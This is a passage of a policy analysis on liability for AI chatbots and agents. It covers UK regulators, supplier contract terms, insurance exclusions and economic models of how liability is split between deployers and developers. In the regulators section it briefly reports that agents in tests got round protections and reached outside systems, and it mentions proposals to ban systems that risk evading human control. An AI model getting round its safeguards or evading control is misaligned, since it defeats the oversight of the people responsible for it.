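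The CMA's comparison of an agent to an employee is fair on responsibility. If a staffing agency replaced all of a shop's customer-service workers overnight without telling it, the shop would still be responsible for what the new workers said. But a new model version can change every conversation at once, while one badly trained employee misleads only the customers he talks to. A shop that uses a chatbot also can't correct the model the way it would correct an employee. It can only rewrite the instructions and hope that the model follows them, or use ordinary software to prevent the mistake.

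The ICO can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the UK GDPR, while the CMA can fine them up to 10% for breaches of consumer law. The coffee machine case wouldn't concern the ICO unless the update also led the agent to read out one customer's order history to another. Several regulators can be involved in the same incident. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service, which could fall to all four regulators. Ashurst also warns of a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread so widely among model providers, system providers and deployers that customers can't tell whom to pursue.

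The British rule avoids some of that confusion by making the business that deals with the customer responsible to her. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) gives small firms much the same advice on data protection. The rule is simple for the customer but hard on the chain, which is held responsible for a change it neither chose nor knew about. It is still defensible, because the chain could have caught the mistake with modest checking and the customer couldn't have caught it. The rule is harder to defend when checking wouldn't have worked, as with a fault that appears once in 50,000 conversations. In that case the chain is closer to an insurer than a wrongdoer. Only the developer sees enough conversations across its customers to notice a pattern, and only if its privacy terms let it look.

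### No fines for agents so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined or issued an order against a company for the conduct of an AI agent. Uber's €825 million fine was over software that Uber had written itself to handle fraud and ratings, and a small claims tribunal, not a regulator, awarded Moffatt $812.02. The rule that an AI system's autonomy does not excuse the company deploying it therefore rests on one small case, a California statute that took effect in January 2026, and guidance, statements and speeches. Nobody has tested how a regulator would treat a company that followed all of the CMA's advice but still broke the rules because of an unexpected update.

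Regulators have made more contact with the developers than that record suggests. The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Britain's AI Security Institute, about reports that agents in tests got round protections and reached outside systems. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) stresses that these are enquiries and that the ICO had not found anyone in breach when it announced them on 8 October. The ICO also announced that ten large developers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The changes include clearer explanations of how they use personal information in training and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO got these commitments by examining the developers directly, without waiting for a case against one of their customers. The commitments would not have helped the coffee-machine customer, because they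 concern the data that goes into a model, not the reliability of its output.

The ICO also called for evidence on agents, with a deadline of 20 November, and will use the answers to write guidance and a statutory code. It acknowledges that current methods of training models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government.

Regulators are dealing first with the developers of personal agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, DRCF (2026) members set out what they expect of firms launching these products. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) gives Meta's Muse as an example and quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A developer that offers a personal agent to the public can't blame a shop in between. Suppose the coffee-machine customer had sent her own agent to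 ask about returns, and it had misreported the correct answer from the chain's agent. The chain would have done nothing wrong, and the company that offered her the agent would have to explain the mistake to the CMA.

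## How pressure on a deployer reaches its supplier

Suppose a regulator fines the appliance chain $5 million because its chatbot misled thousands of customers about returns. If the fault was in the model, the chain can't fix it, but it could pass on some of the pressure by claiming money back from its supplier, asking harder questions the next time it buys, or switching to another one. Its insurer might pay and then pursue the supplier itself. To do any of this well, the chain has to know what went wrong, and its suppliers may hold most of the evidence.

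### What suppliers promise

The large developers' standard terms give a deployer little help with a fine for misleading customers. OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses (the online version of May 2025) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* both contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, but it applies only when a third party claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property, such as a copyright. For most other losses, both agreements cap how much one party can recover from the other.

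| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation | None on performance; the service comes "as is" |
| Liability cap | Customer's payments over the previous 12 months | Customer's fees over the previous 12 months |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims about its content, its misuse of the service or any application it built | Claims about the data it supplied or its misuse of the service |

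The customer's indemnity shifts liability from the model supplier to the customer. If the buyer of the coffee machine sued OpenAI, the vendor that built the chatbot would have to cover OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it could still cover a dispute over what the vendor wrote in the system prompt. Microsoft's *Model specific terms* require businesses that use Meta's Llama models through Microsoft's cloud service to indemnify Meta.

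Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises accurate answers. OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for judging whether the output is accurate enough for their purposes. Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A vendor that left out the warning would itself be in breach, which would weaken any claim it made against Anthropic. Including the warning might not protect companies in the supply chain from liability either, since Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot linked to the correct policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its agentic features responsible for overseeing the agents and for what they do.

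Google and Microsoft also concentrate on intellectual property. Google Cloud covers claims about its training data and about output. According to ConductAtlas, a service that summarises companies' terms, a Google Cloud liability cap is also tied to 12 months of fees. Microsoft defends customers against claims over output, but its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires those who can configure the safety systems themselves to put specified protections in place first.

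Smaller AI vendors seem to promise less. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for online software in general. Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. 17% promised that the product would match its documentation, against 42% for online software, and 17% committed to complying with all applicable laws, against 36%. Liability caps were about equally common, at 88% and 81%. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts the sample contained. The figures come from TermScout, a contract certification company whose chief executive is Mack, according to the biography in Mack (2026), *From Boilerplate to Architecture*. It is plausible that AI vendors promise less, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

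Anthropic commits to obeying the laws that apply to providing its service. Regulatory pressure on a shop wouldn't reach Anthropic much through this commitment, because the duty not to mislead shoppers about refunds belongs to the shop.

### How much of the fine the supplier pays

Suppose the chain pays its vendor $200,000 a year under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The vendor would owe at most 4% of the $5 million fine, and the chain would bear at least $4.8 million.

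The vendor may well pay nothing. The chain has to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the vendor never promised accurate answers. The vendor might also argue that the fine is an indirect loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude liability for indirect losses, with some exceptions in OpenAI's case, and a vendor has good reason to do the same.

Copyright claims work differently. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps its indemnity for these claims, so a direct customer that lost a $5 million case over a model's output could recover the whole sum unless an exception applied.

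The developer is further from the fine than the vendor, and the caps protect it best when its own model is at fault. Suppose the vendor serves 50 retailers at $200,000 each and pays the developer $1.5 million a year for the model. If a regulator fines one retailer, the vendor owes it at most $200,000 and could in theory recover all of that from the developer, which would then bear 4% of the fine. Now suppose a flaw in the model misleads customers of all 50 retailers, and each pays $5 million:

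- total fines: 50 × $5 million = $250 million
- the most the vendor owes the retailers: 50 × $200,000 = $10 million
- the most the developer owes the vendor: $1.5 million, or 0.6% of the fines

The vendor bears the other $8.5 million, if it can pay, and the retailers bear 96% of the total. Fines multiply as a flaw spreads, but the developer's cap stays the same.

A large buyer can negotiate the cap on its vendor's liability. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) looked at technology contracts generally, before most companies were buying generative AI. It found that customers usually wasted their time by asking for unlimited liability, as did vendors by asking for a cap below 12 months' fees. But over 32% of negotiated agreements had a second, usually higher cap for particular claims, compared with about 6% of vendors' own forms. If the chain had a second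 cap of five times its annual fees, it could recover $1 million, or 20% of the fine. These caps mostly cover data-related claims, breaches of confidentiality and indemnities, so one might apply if the chatbot leaked order histories, but probably not if it misquoted the returns policy.

OpenAI's liability cap also does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer that released a model knowing that it invented refund policies might have to pay much more, but the customer would need internal test results to prove that the developer knew. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, although its cap applies only as far as the law allows.

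The chain has no contract with the developer, so it would have to sue for negligence. In a July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further downstream, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). The chain could reply that the harm was foreseeable because language models are widely known to misstate documents. The statement covers English law and isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out.

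### Why copyright is different

Customers' worries about copyright changed AI developers' terms. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all introduced some protection against copyright claims over generated output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. When Microsoft extended its commitment to customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud, it said it wanted to address their concerns about infringement liability.

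This is good evidence that suppliers respond when customers fear being held liable. It doesn't show that fines have the same effect, because the customers feared lawsuits from authors and artists, not action by a regulator. The evidence also concerns changes to suppliers' contracts, not their models, though Microsoft's conditions probably led some customers to switch on filters they would otherwise have ignored.

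Developers have good reason to treat copyright separately from accuracy. The developer chose the training data and would have to defend that choice in court even without an indemnity. A lawsuit over training data also raises much the same questions for every customer. A wrong answer about returns, however, may come from a policy file that the developer never saw, so an indemnity for accuracy would make the developer insure the work of thousands of customers. That objection is weaker when the flaw is a general tendency of the model, and a developer could offer an indemnity limited to failures that appear in its own tests.

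### Test results, audits and leaving

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Business Law Today (2024) advises companies that spend heavily on AI to negotiate terms on bias, security, warranties and the vendor's liability. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract software company Thoughtriver, lists rights to audit AI systems among the clauses that are becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations among those that buyers and sellers still dispute. If that is right, customers are gaining audit rights faster than rights to compensation for the faults they find.

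A deployer's right to audit its supplier may not cover how well the AI performs. OpenAI will send a business customer its latest independent audit report once a year on request, but the report is about security, so a customer can't learn from it how often the model ignores a returns policy. The Rite Aid order had a similar gap, since its vendor checks concerned data security. In Europe, the GDPR requires a processor to let the controller audit how it handles personal data, but this doesn't extend to whether the AI's answers are right.

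Much of the pressure stops at the vendor between the deployer and the model's developer. Lawyers and purchasing teams at large companies increasingly ask AI startups to cover losses from hallucinations and biased or harmful output, as well as from infringement, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Indemnifying AI Output*. A startup that agrees in order to win a bank's business may be buying its model on the standard terms above, in which case it has promised the bank far more than the developer has promised it. The startup has a strong reason to test the model, restrict what it can say and choose a better one, but it can't retrain the model.

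A customer that leaves can cost its supplier more than one that sues. If the chain would otherwise have stayed with its vendor for five years, its departure costs the vendor $1 million in revenue, five times what the chain could recover under the cap. The developer would lose little. In the example with 50 retailers, one retailer accounts for about $30,000 of the $1.5 million that the vendor pays each year for the model. The developer would lose the full amount if the vendor moved to a rival's model. But the regulator did not fine the vendor, which will probably move only if enough retailers complain.

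Switching also takes work. A vendor has to rewrite its prompts for the new model and rerun its tests, and the new model will have faults of its own. Rite Aid changed its facial recognition vendor and still got thousands of false matches. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time under its terms. OpenAI's customers who leave still owe any minimum spending they committed to, unless they leave because OpenAI broke the contract.

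OpenAI's customers may also leave if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, but they must decide within five business days of being told. The update that made the chain's refund agent too generous might not qualify, since the new model could do everything the old one could. The chain would find much the same indemnity and cap at a rival, so switching probably wouldn't improve its contract, though it might get a better model.

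The penalties described so far provide little evidence that a supplier changed its product because a regulator had punished a customer. Rite Aid and the Swedish police both used outside suppliers, but the FTC left Rite Aid's suppliers free to sell the same product to other shops, and Clearview, which supplied the police, apparently kept its database. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and a vendor that fixed its software to keep a customer would have no reason to announce it.

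There are more predictions that this pressure will reach suppliers than recorded cases of it. Mack thinks the current contract terms are arguably unsustainable and expects AI contracts to add bias audits and guarantees of legal compliance. She may be right, especially in banking and health, where a buyer that can't explain a decision may not be able to use the product legally. But these are changes vendors could make, and her own figures show that most had not made them.

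### Insurance

An insurer could press a supplier in ways that a single deployer can't. If it covered thousands of chatbots, it would see which models led to more claims and could charge deployers more for using them. After paying a deployer's claim, it could also sue the supplier in the deployer's place. But during 2026 many American insurers prepared to exclude generative AI from their policies.

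Verisk owns ISO, the main source of standard policy wording for American insurers. In January, Verisk made available three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims from the public. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reproduces Verisk's descriptions. The widest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Of the two narrower ones, one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

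*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use these exclusions or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. Filings show what wording an insurer may use, but not how many businesses have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge a higher premium instead.

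These exclusions would have made little difference in the cases described so far. The coffee-machine customer lost money but was not injured or defamed, so general liability insurance probably wouldn't have covered her claim anyway. Such policies often cover wrongful detention, which is closer to what Rite Aid's customers suffered, but face-matching software probably doesn't count as generative AI. The exclusions would more clearly remove cover if a chatbot falsely called a customer a thief.

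Professional liability insurance, which pays for financial losses caused by bad advice or poor service, matters more to a company with a chatbot. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading there too and that most business clients haven't checked their policies. Many policies still don't mention AI, which may lead to disputes over claims, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Insurers often refuse to pay regulators' fines anyway, so the chain would rely on its policy mainly for customers' claims and legal costs.

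Businesses that lose cover can't easily replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, filled the gap. Specialist insurers outside that system may still sell such cover.

Insurance exclusions for AI could increase or reduce the pressure on suppliers. A chain without coverage has more to lose, and so more reason to question its vendor. But the exclusions also weaken the vendor's promises. Fenwick warns that a customer gains little from being named on its vendor's policy if the policy excludes AI risks. Suppose a startup has promised to cover the chain's entire $5 million fine, but has $1 million in the bank and no insurance for AI. The chain gets $1 million at most, and the startup goes bankrupt before it can fix the chatbot.

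### Who holds the evidence

A deployer that can't show where the fault lay will struggle to use any of these channels. The regulator will ask what went wrong, and so will the vendor if the deployer claims under the contract. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, which Piernot wrote with Ana Jankov for the privacy professionals' association IAPP in November 2026, argues that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. They write that EU law is getting better at deciding who has the duty, but a decision may depend on models, data, software and business rules that belong to several companies.

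Many businesses log only what goes into an AI service and what comes out. Piernot and Jankov point out that these logs often omit the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds that turned a score into a decision. Developers also update or replace the models they host, so a company may be unable to work out which configuration produced a disputed result. In the case of a refused loan, the evidence might be spread out like this:

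| Evidence | Who probably holds it | Can the lender get it a year later? |
|---|---|---|
| The application and the refusal | Lender | Yes |
| The prompt and retrieved documents | Software vendor | If the vendor logged them |
| The threshold for refusing | Lender or vendor | If somebody recorded changes to it |
| The model version used that day | Vendor or developer | If somebody logged it |
| A working copy of that version | Developer | Until the developer retires it |
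| The training data and internal tests | Developer | Only if the developer agrees |

The lender can deal with most of this itself by requiring its vendor to keep complete logs, which is probably cheap compared with a penalty. The last two rows are harder because the lender needs a working copy of the old model to rerun the application with one detail changed and see whether the decision changes. It also needs the developer's tests to show that the developer knew about a weakness.

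Even the developer may not know why its model gave a particular answer, but it could rerun the old version a thousand times and count how often the mistake recurs. That would usually be enough to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the vendor's prompt, a distinction that companies in the supply chain need to make to pass on any of the blame. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* predicts that disputes over evidence and causation will be central to AI cases in England, where contracts will probably be the main way of dividing liability.

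### What the parliamentary committee proposed

In September 2026, after a year-long inquiry with more than 70 written submissions, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that it is often unclear why AI systems produce their results. It also found that people are often unaware that AI has affected them, which gives them no reason to complain to a regulator.

British laws that could apply to AI mainly take effect when somebody uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Regulators can't require tests before a system is released or block its release if the risks are too high. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

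*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's 20 formal recommendations. The committee wants a new AI law requiring every company in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Duties would vary by role and be heavier where the risk is greater. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. A single regulator would set codes of practice and punish breaches. The committee also wants to ban the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control.

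Duties on developers would help the appliance chain even if no regulator ever enforced them against the developer of the chain's model. A developer that had to test its model and document the results could show them to customers who asked, and a customer could compare two developers before choosing. The size of the benefit would depend on whether the law let deployers see the results.

The committee's view that deployers are poorly placed to prevent harm is fair for a small shop whose chatbot changed overnight, but not for Rite Aid or the Swedish police, who could have prevented their own breaches. A law that moved too much responsibility to suppliers would be too lenient on deployers like those two. The committee's plan to divide duties by role should avoid that if Parliament divides them sensibly.

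Parliament shows no sign of doing so soon. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 but had not introduced an AI bill by October 2026. It had two months to answer the committee, and the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI. The committee thinks several approaches may be necessary, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which a regulator could enforce without first fining a company that deployed the system.

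## What economic models predict

The parliamentary committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent a harm. Economists have a stricter version of this idea, which puts the cost of a harm on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm, and nobody else has to spend anything.

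The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) applies the least-cost avoider test to financial firms. It argues that when a broker breaks securities law using a generic AI model, the broker is far more likely than the developer to be the party that could have prevented the violation at the lowest cost. That seems right for a single broker, who knows the clients while the developer does not.

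The least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, can change when many deployers share a problem. Suppose that reading enough transcripts to catch a chatbot's false promises costs each retailer $50,000 a year, and that correcting the tendency in the model would cost the developer $400,000. If only one retailer uses the chatbot, that retailer is the least-cost avoider. If fifty use it, they would spend $2.5 million a year between them, so the developer is the least-cost avoider. A regulator that looks at one retailer at a time will wrongly conclude that the retailers should fix the problem.

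*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites studies that tend to find the developer is the least-cost avoider for AI. Deployers can still reduce harm, but less so as models act more independently and developers know more than their customers about how the models behave.

Often both the deployer and the developer of an AI system can reduce the harm it causes. Suppose a chatbot will cause $10 million of harm if neither acts. The deployer can prevent $3 million of it by monitoring transcripts, and the developer can prevent $6 million by retraining the model.

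| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Deployer monitors | $1 million | $7 million | $8 million |
| Developer retrains | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Both | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |

If the law could make only the developer or the deployer act, it should choose the developer. But it would do better to get both to act, an option that is overlooked when looking for a single least-cost avoider.

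In theory, a regulator could still achieve this by holding only the deployer responsible. The deployer would monitor and pay the developer $2 million to retrain the model, because retraining would save the deployer $6 million. A large bank might be able to arrange that, but a shop that buys on standard terms can't commission a new version of a frontier model.

### Fines that a company cannot pay

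A company deciding whether to take a precaution compares the cost with the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To make the company treat the harm as its own, the fine must equal the harm divided by that chance. If the harm is $10 million and the regulator catches one offender in five, the fine has to be $50 million.

Real fines rarely follow this formula. The European maximums depend on a company's turnover, regardless of its chance of being caught. The formula also has to account for the chance that regulators can collect the fine, and European regulators failed to collect theirs from Clearview.

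The formula also fails when the company is too small to pay the fine. A deployer worth $5 million can lose at most that much from a $50 million fine. With a one in five chance of being caught, it expects to lose at most $1 million, a tenth of the harm.

The effect on precautions is worse than that figure suggests. Monitoring would reduce the harm to $7 million and the fine to $35 million, but the fine would take everything the deployer has with or without monitoring, so spending $1 million on it would save the deployer nothing. If every offender were caught, the fine would be $10 million without monitoring and $7 million with it, both still more than the deployer's $5 million. Catching every offender might, however, persuade the deployer to give up the chatbot.

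Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. The economist Steven Shavell showed that companies disregard any liability beyond their assets, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026). The paper describes the problem as particularly acute for AI legal services, because early-stage companies with little money often provide them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the same behaviour.

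That paper's remedy is compulsory insurance, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. Suppose the law required the deployer to insure against the whole $50 million, and the insurer charged a premium equal to its expected payout. The premium would be $10 million with no precautions, $7 million with monitoring, and $1 million if the developer had also retrained the model. A deployer worth $5 million could afford only the $1 million premium, so it would have to find a better model or stop using chatbots.

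This depends on whether the insurer can see which precautions the deployer and developer have taken. It also works better for compensation than for fines, which insurers often refuse to cover.

### A weak rule that lowers safety

Unlike the examples so far, the model by Laufer and colleagues allows the developer's behaviour to change when the law puts pressure on the deployer. The developer first raises the product's safety from zero to *b0*. The deployer then adapts the product to a particular use and raises its safety further to *b1*. A safer product earns more revenue. The developer receives a fraction *d* of that revenue and the deployer gets the rest.

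Each pays for its own work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement, so the second half of a job costs three times as much as the first. Their profits are:

- developer: *U_G* = *d* × *r* × *b1* − *c0* × *b0*²
- deployer: *U_D* = (1 − *d*) × *r* × *b1* − *c1* × (*b1* − *b0*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c0* and *c1* determine the cost of the work. The arithmetic is simplest when *r*, *c0* and *c1* all equal 1 and *d* is fixed at one half.

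Without regulation, the deployer keeps improving the product until the next bit of work costs as much as it earns. With these numbers, it stops 0.25 above wherever the developer left off. The developer knows this, so it expects each unit of its own work to add a full unit to the final product, and it also adds 0.25. Safety reaches 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875 (0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs).

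Suppose a regulator bars the deployer from selling a product with safety below 0.49. The rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded the minimum. The developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 even if it receives a model with no safety work. If the developer does nothing, it earns half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule. The deployer then has to do all the work, which costs 0.2401 and leaves it about 0.005. It accepts because it would otherwise earn nothing.

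A 2% fall in safety is small, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. If the floor is 0.38, the developer still prefers to do nothing, because half of 0.38 is 0.19, and safety falls by almost a quarter. The developer returns to its old behaviour only if the floor is below 0.375.

| Rule | Developer's work | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
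| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on the deployer alone raises safety, but the developer does only enough safety work to keep the deployer from withdrawing, and takes all the profit. When the regulator sets a minimum standard for both, they split the work evenly and each earns more than it would with no rule.

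They could not have reached that result by a handshake. If the developer did its 0.5 with no rule in force, the deployer would add its usual 0.25 and stop at 0.75. It would earn 0.3125, and the developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earned at the start. The developer expects this and never does the extra work. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device, because it lets each company rely on the other to finish the job, and they suggest that this may be why some companies ask for it. (A large developer might also like rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.)

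The half-and-half split is a simplification. In the paper's own version of the 0.49 example, the two companies first agree on the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, does half the work and earns 0.37, while the deployer earns nothing. Safety still falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of game, for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule backfires, and the harm grows with the developer's share. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which products have performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the floor was just below the level the market would reach by itself.

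### Competing deployers and negotiated fees

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, looked for this backfiring in a different model and did not find it. In this model, one developer sells access to several deployers who compete for the same customers. In one of Tsoy's examples, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad advice about cancelling a booking. When such accidents happen, the deployers face fines or lose reputation.

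The developer first does some safety training, which benefits every deployer. Each deployer then negotiates its fee, does extra safety training on its own data, and sets its level of production. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

A deployer keeps adding data until more would cost as much as the accidents it would prevent. It therefore has a target for the total, and the developer's work counts towards it. Suppose the target is 100 units, of which the developer supplies 40. In Tsoy's formulas, rules would then have these effects:

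| Rule | Developer supplies | Each deployer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Deployers must reach 90 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Deployers must reach 120 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Developer must reach 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Developer must reach 130 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

A weak rule on deployers has no effect, and no rule lowers total safety. A moderate rule on the developer doesn't raise safety either, because deployers respond by doing less. It does save money, since the developer does once what every deployer had been doing separately. A very strict rule could lead deployers to stop using AI or the developer to leave the market.

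Heavier fines on deployers raise safety in this model, but they don't necessarily lead the developer to do more safety training. Suppose larger fines raise the target from 100 units of training to 130. Each deployer then adds 90 units instead of 60, and the developer still supplies 40. Deployers pay the developer for saving them work. Each unit of its training saves every deployer a unit of their own, and that unit costs the same to produce whatever the size of the fines. The developer responds to fines only if the deployers do no safety training themselves, because then only its training prevents accidents.

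Many small shops are in that position because they buy a finished chatbot and never train anything. They also have the least power of any customers to negotiate. Tsoy's result is therefore encouraging for a market of small deployers but less so for a market of sophisticated ones, where a regulator could fine deployers for years without the model changing.

Competition makes deployers invest more in safety than is best for them as a group, because a safer chatbot wins customers from rivals. The developer may invest too little. All the deployers benefit from its safety work and together would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee and has no reason to pay for the benefit to the others.

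Tsoy also found that moving liability to the developer doesn't change safety if the law only divides the existing costs differently. Suppose a deployer pays $200,000 a year for a model and expects $50,000 a year in accident costs, and a new law makes the developer bear $20,000 of them. The developer raises its fee to $220,000. The deployer still pays $250,000 in total, and both companies invest as much in safety as before.

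New liability, on top of what deployers already bear, can raise or lower investment in safety. That investment depends on the accident costs that training can prevent, multiplied by the potential profit on each sale. If new liability raises preventable costs by 10% and cuts potential profit by 2%, the product rises by about 8% and safety improves. If it raises preventable costs by only 2% and cuts potential profit by 5%, perhaps because the developer has to defend lawsuits over errors that training could not have removed, the product falls by about 3% and the companies invest less in safety.

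### Why the models disagree

Tsoy says the backfiring occurs because Laufer and colleagues use a simple cost formula and do not directly model competition between deployers or the bargaining process. The point about bargaining is a little harsh, since the companies in their model do bargain over how to split the revenue. But they bargain before the developer does any work, and that timing matters a great deal.

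In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share is settled in advance, so if the developer skips its safety work, the deployer bears all of the extra cost. In Tsoy's model, the fee is settled later, and the deployer pays less for a model that needs a lot of repair.

Regulation no longer backfires in Laufer and colleagues' example if only the payment changes. In this version, the deployer keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a fixed fee equal to half of the deployer's gain. The two agree on the fee after the developer has done its work. Without regulation, the developer still raises safety to 0.25, and the deployer, which now keeps the full reward for its own work, raises it to 0.75. The deployer's gain is 0.5, so the fee is 0.25. If a rule requires the deployer to reach 0.74 and the developer does nothing, the deployer must spend about 0.55 to comply, which reduces its gain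 to 0.19 and the fee to less than 0.1. The developer would be worse off, so it still raises safety to 0.25.

Which payment arrangement is more realistic depends on the customer. A bank negotiating over a finished model is close to Tsoy's case, and can ask for a discount if it has to do a lot of testing. A vendor paying list prices can't negotiate a discount, so its testing costs affect the developer only if the vendor stops buying. Laufer and colleagues' warning is probably more relevant to this vendor, although list prices are not a share of revenue either.

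Both models also assume that the deployer can tell how much safety work the developer has done. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that the deployer can't. In its model, an expert such as a doctor asks an AI system whether a risky treatment is safe and can pay to check the answer, though a check catches only some hallucinations. The developer can make the system more accurate, but the doctor sees only the general state of the technology, not how much this developer spent on accuracy.

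If the law holds only the doctor liable, the doctor checks exactly as often as is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because it can't charge more for an improvement nobody can see. Tsoy's fee mechanism would fail here for the same reason.

If the law holds the developer liable, the developer invests in reliability, but how much depends on how well doctors check the AI's output. Suppose a treatment harms 60% of a certain group of patients, each case of harm costs $100,000, and the AI approves the treatment half the time when it hallucinates. If doctors never check, each percentage point of reliability saves the developer about $300 per patient. If doctors check and catch 80% of hallucinations, it saves about $60, so better checking can lead the developer to invest less and make the AI less accurate.

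Doctors tend to check less when somebody else will pay for the mistake. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding the deployer liable is better only where its checks are essential, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without them. A third option makes the developer liable only if the deployer did its checks, but a court would then need proof of the checks.

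The assumption that buyers can't see accuracy fits the information deployers can get from developers today, such as audit reports that cover security but not errors. It is too strong for large customers, who can test a model before buying it. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a developer's promise to cover copyright claims can reassure customers because having to pay gives the developer a reason to prevent the problem.

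### Where the assumptions fail

Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for anyone who ignores a safety floor, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Neither assumption is close to the enforcement that deployers face. The FTC opened its inquiry into Rite Aid only after eight years of false accusations against the chain's customers, and no regulator appears to have fined anyone over an AI agent.

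Weak enforcement can sharply reduce safety in the 0.49 example. Suppose the developer has stopped its safety work because it expects the deployer to obey the rule. The deployer earns 0.005 if it obeys and 0.0625 if it ignores the rule and does its usual 0.25 of safety work. If it has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine must be about 0.29 to make obeying worthwhile, more than four times what it earns by ignoring the rule. With a smaller fine, safety drops to 0.25, which is the worst outcome and half the level without any rule. A developer that expected this would go back to doing its own share, and safety would return to 0.5.

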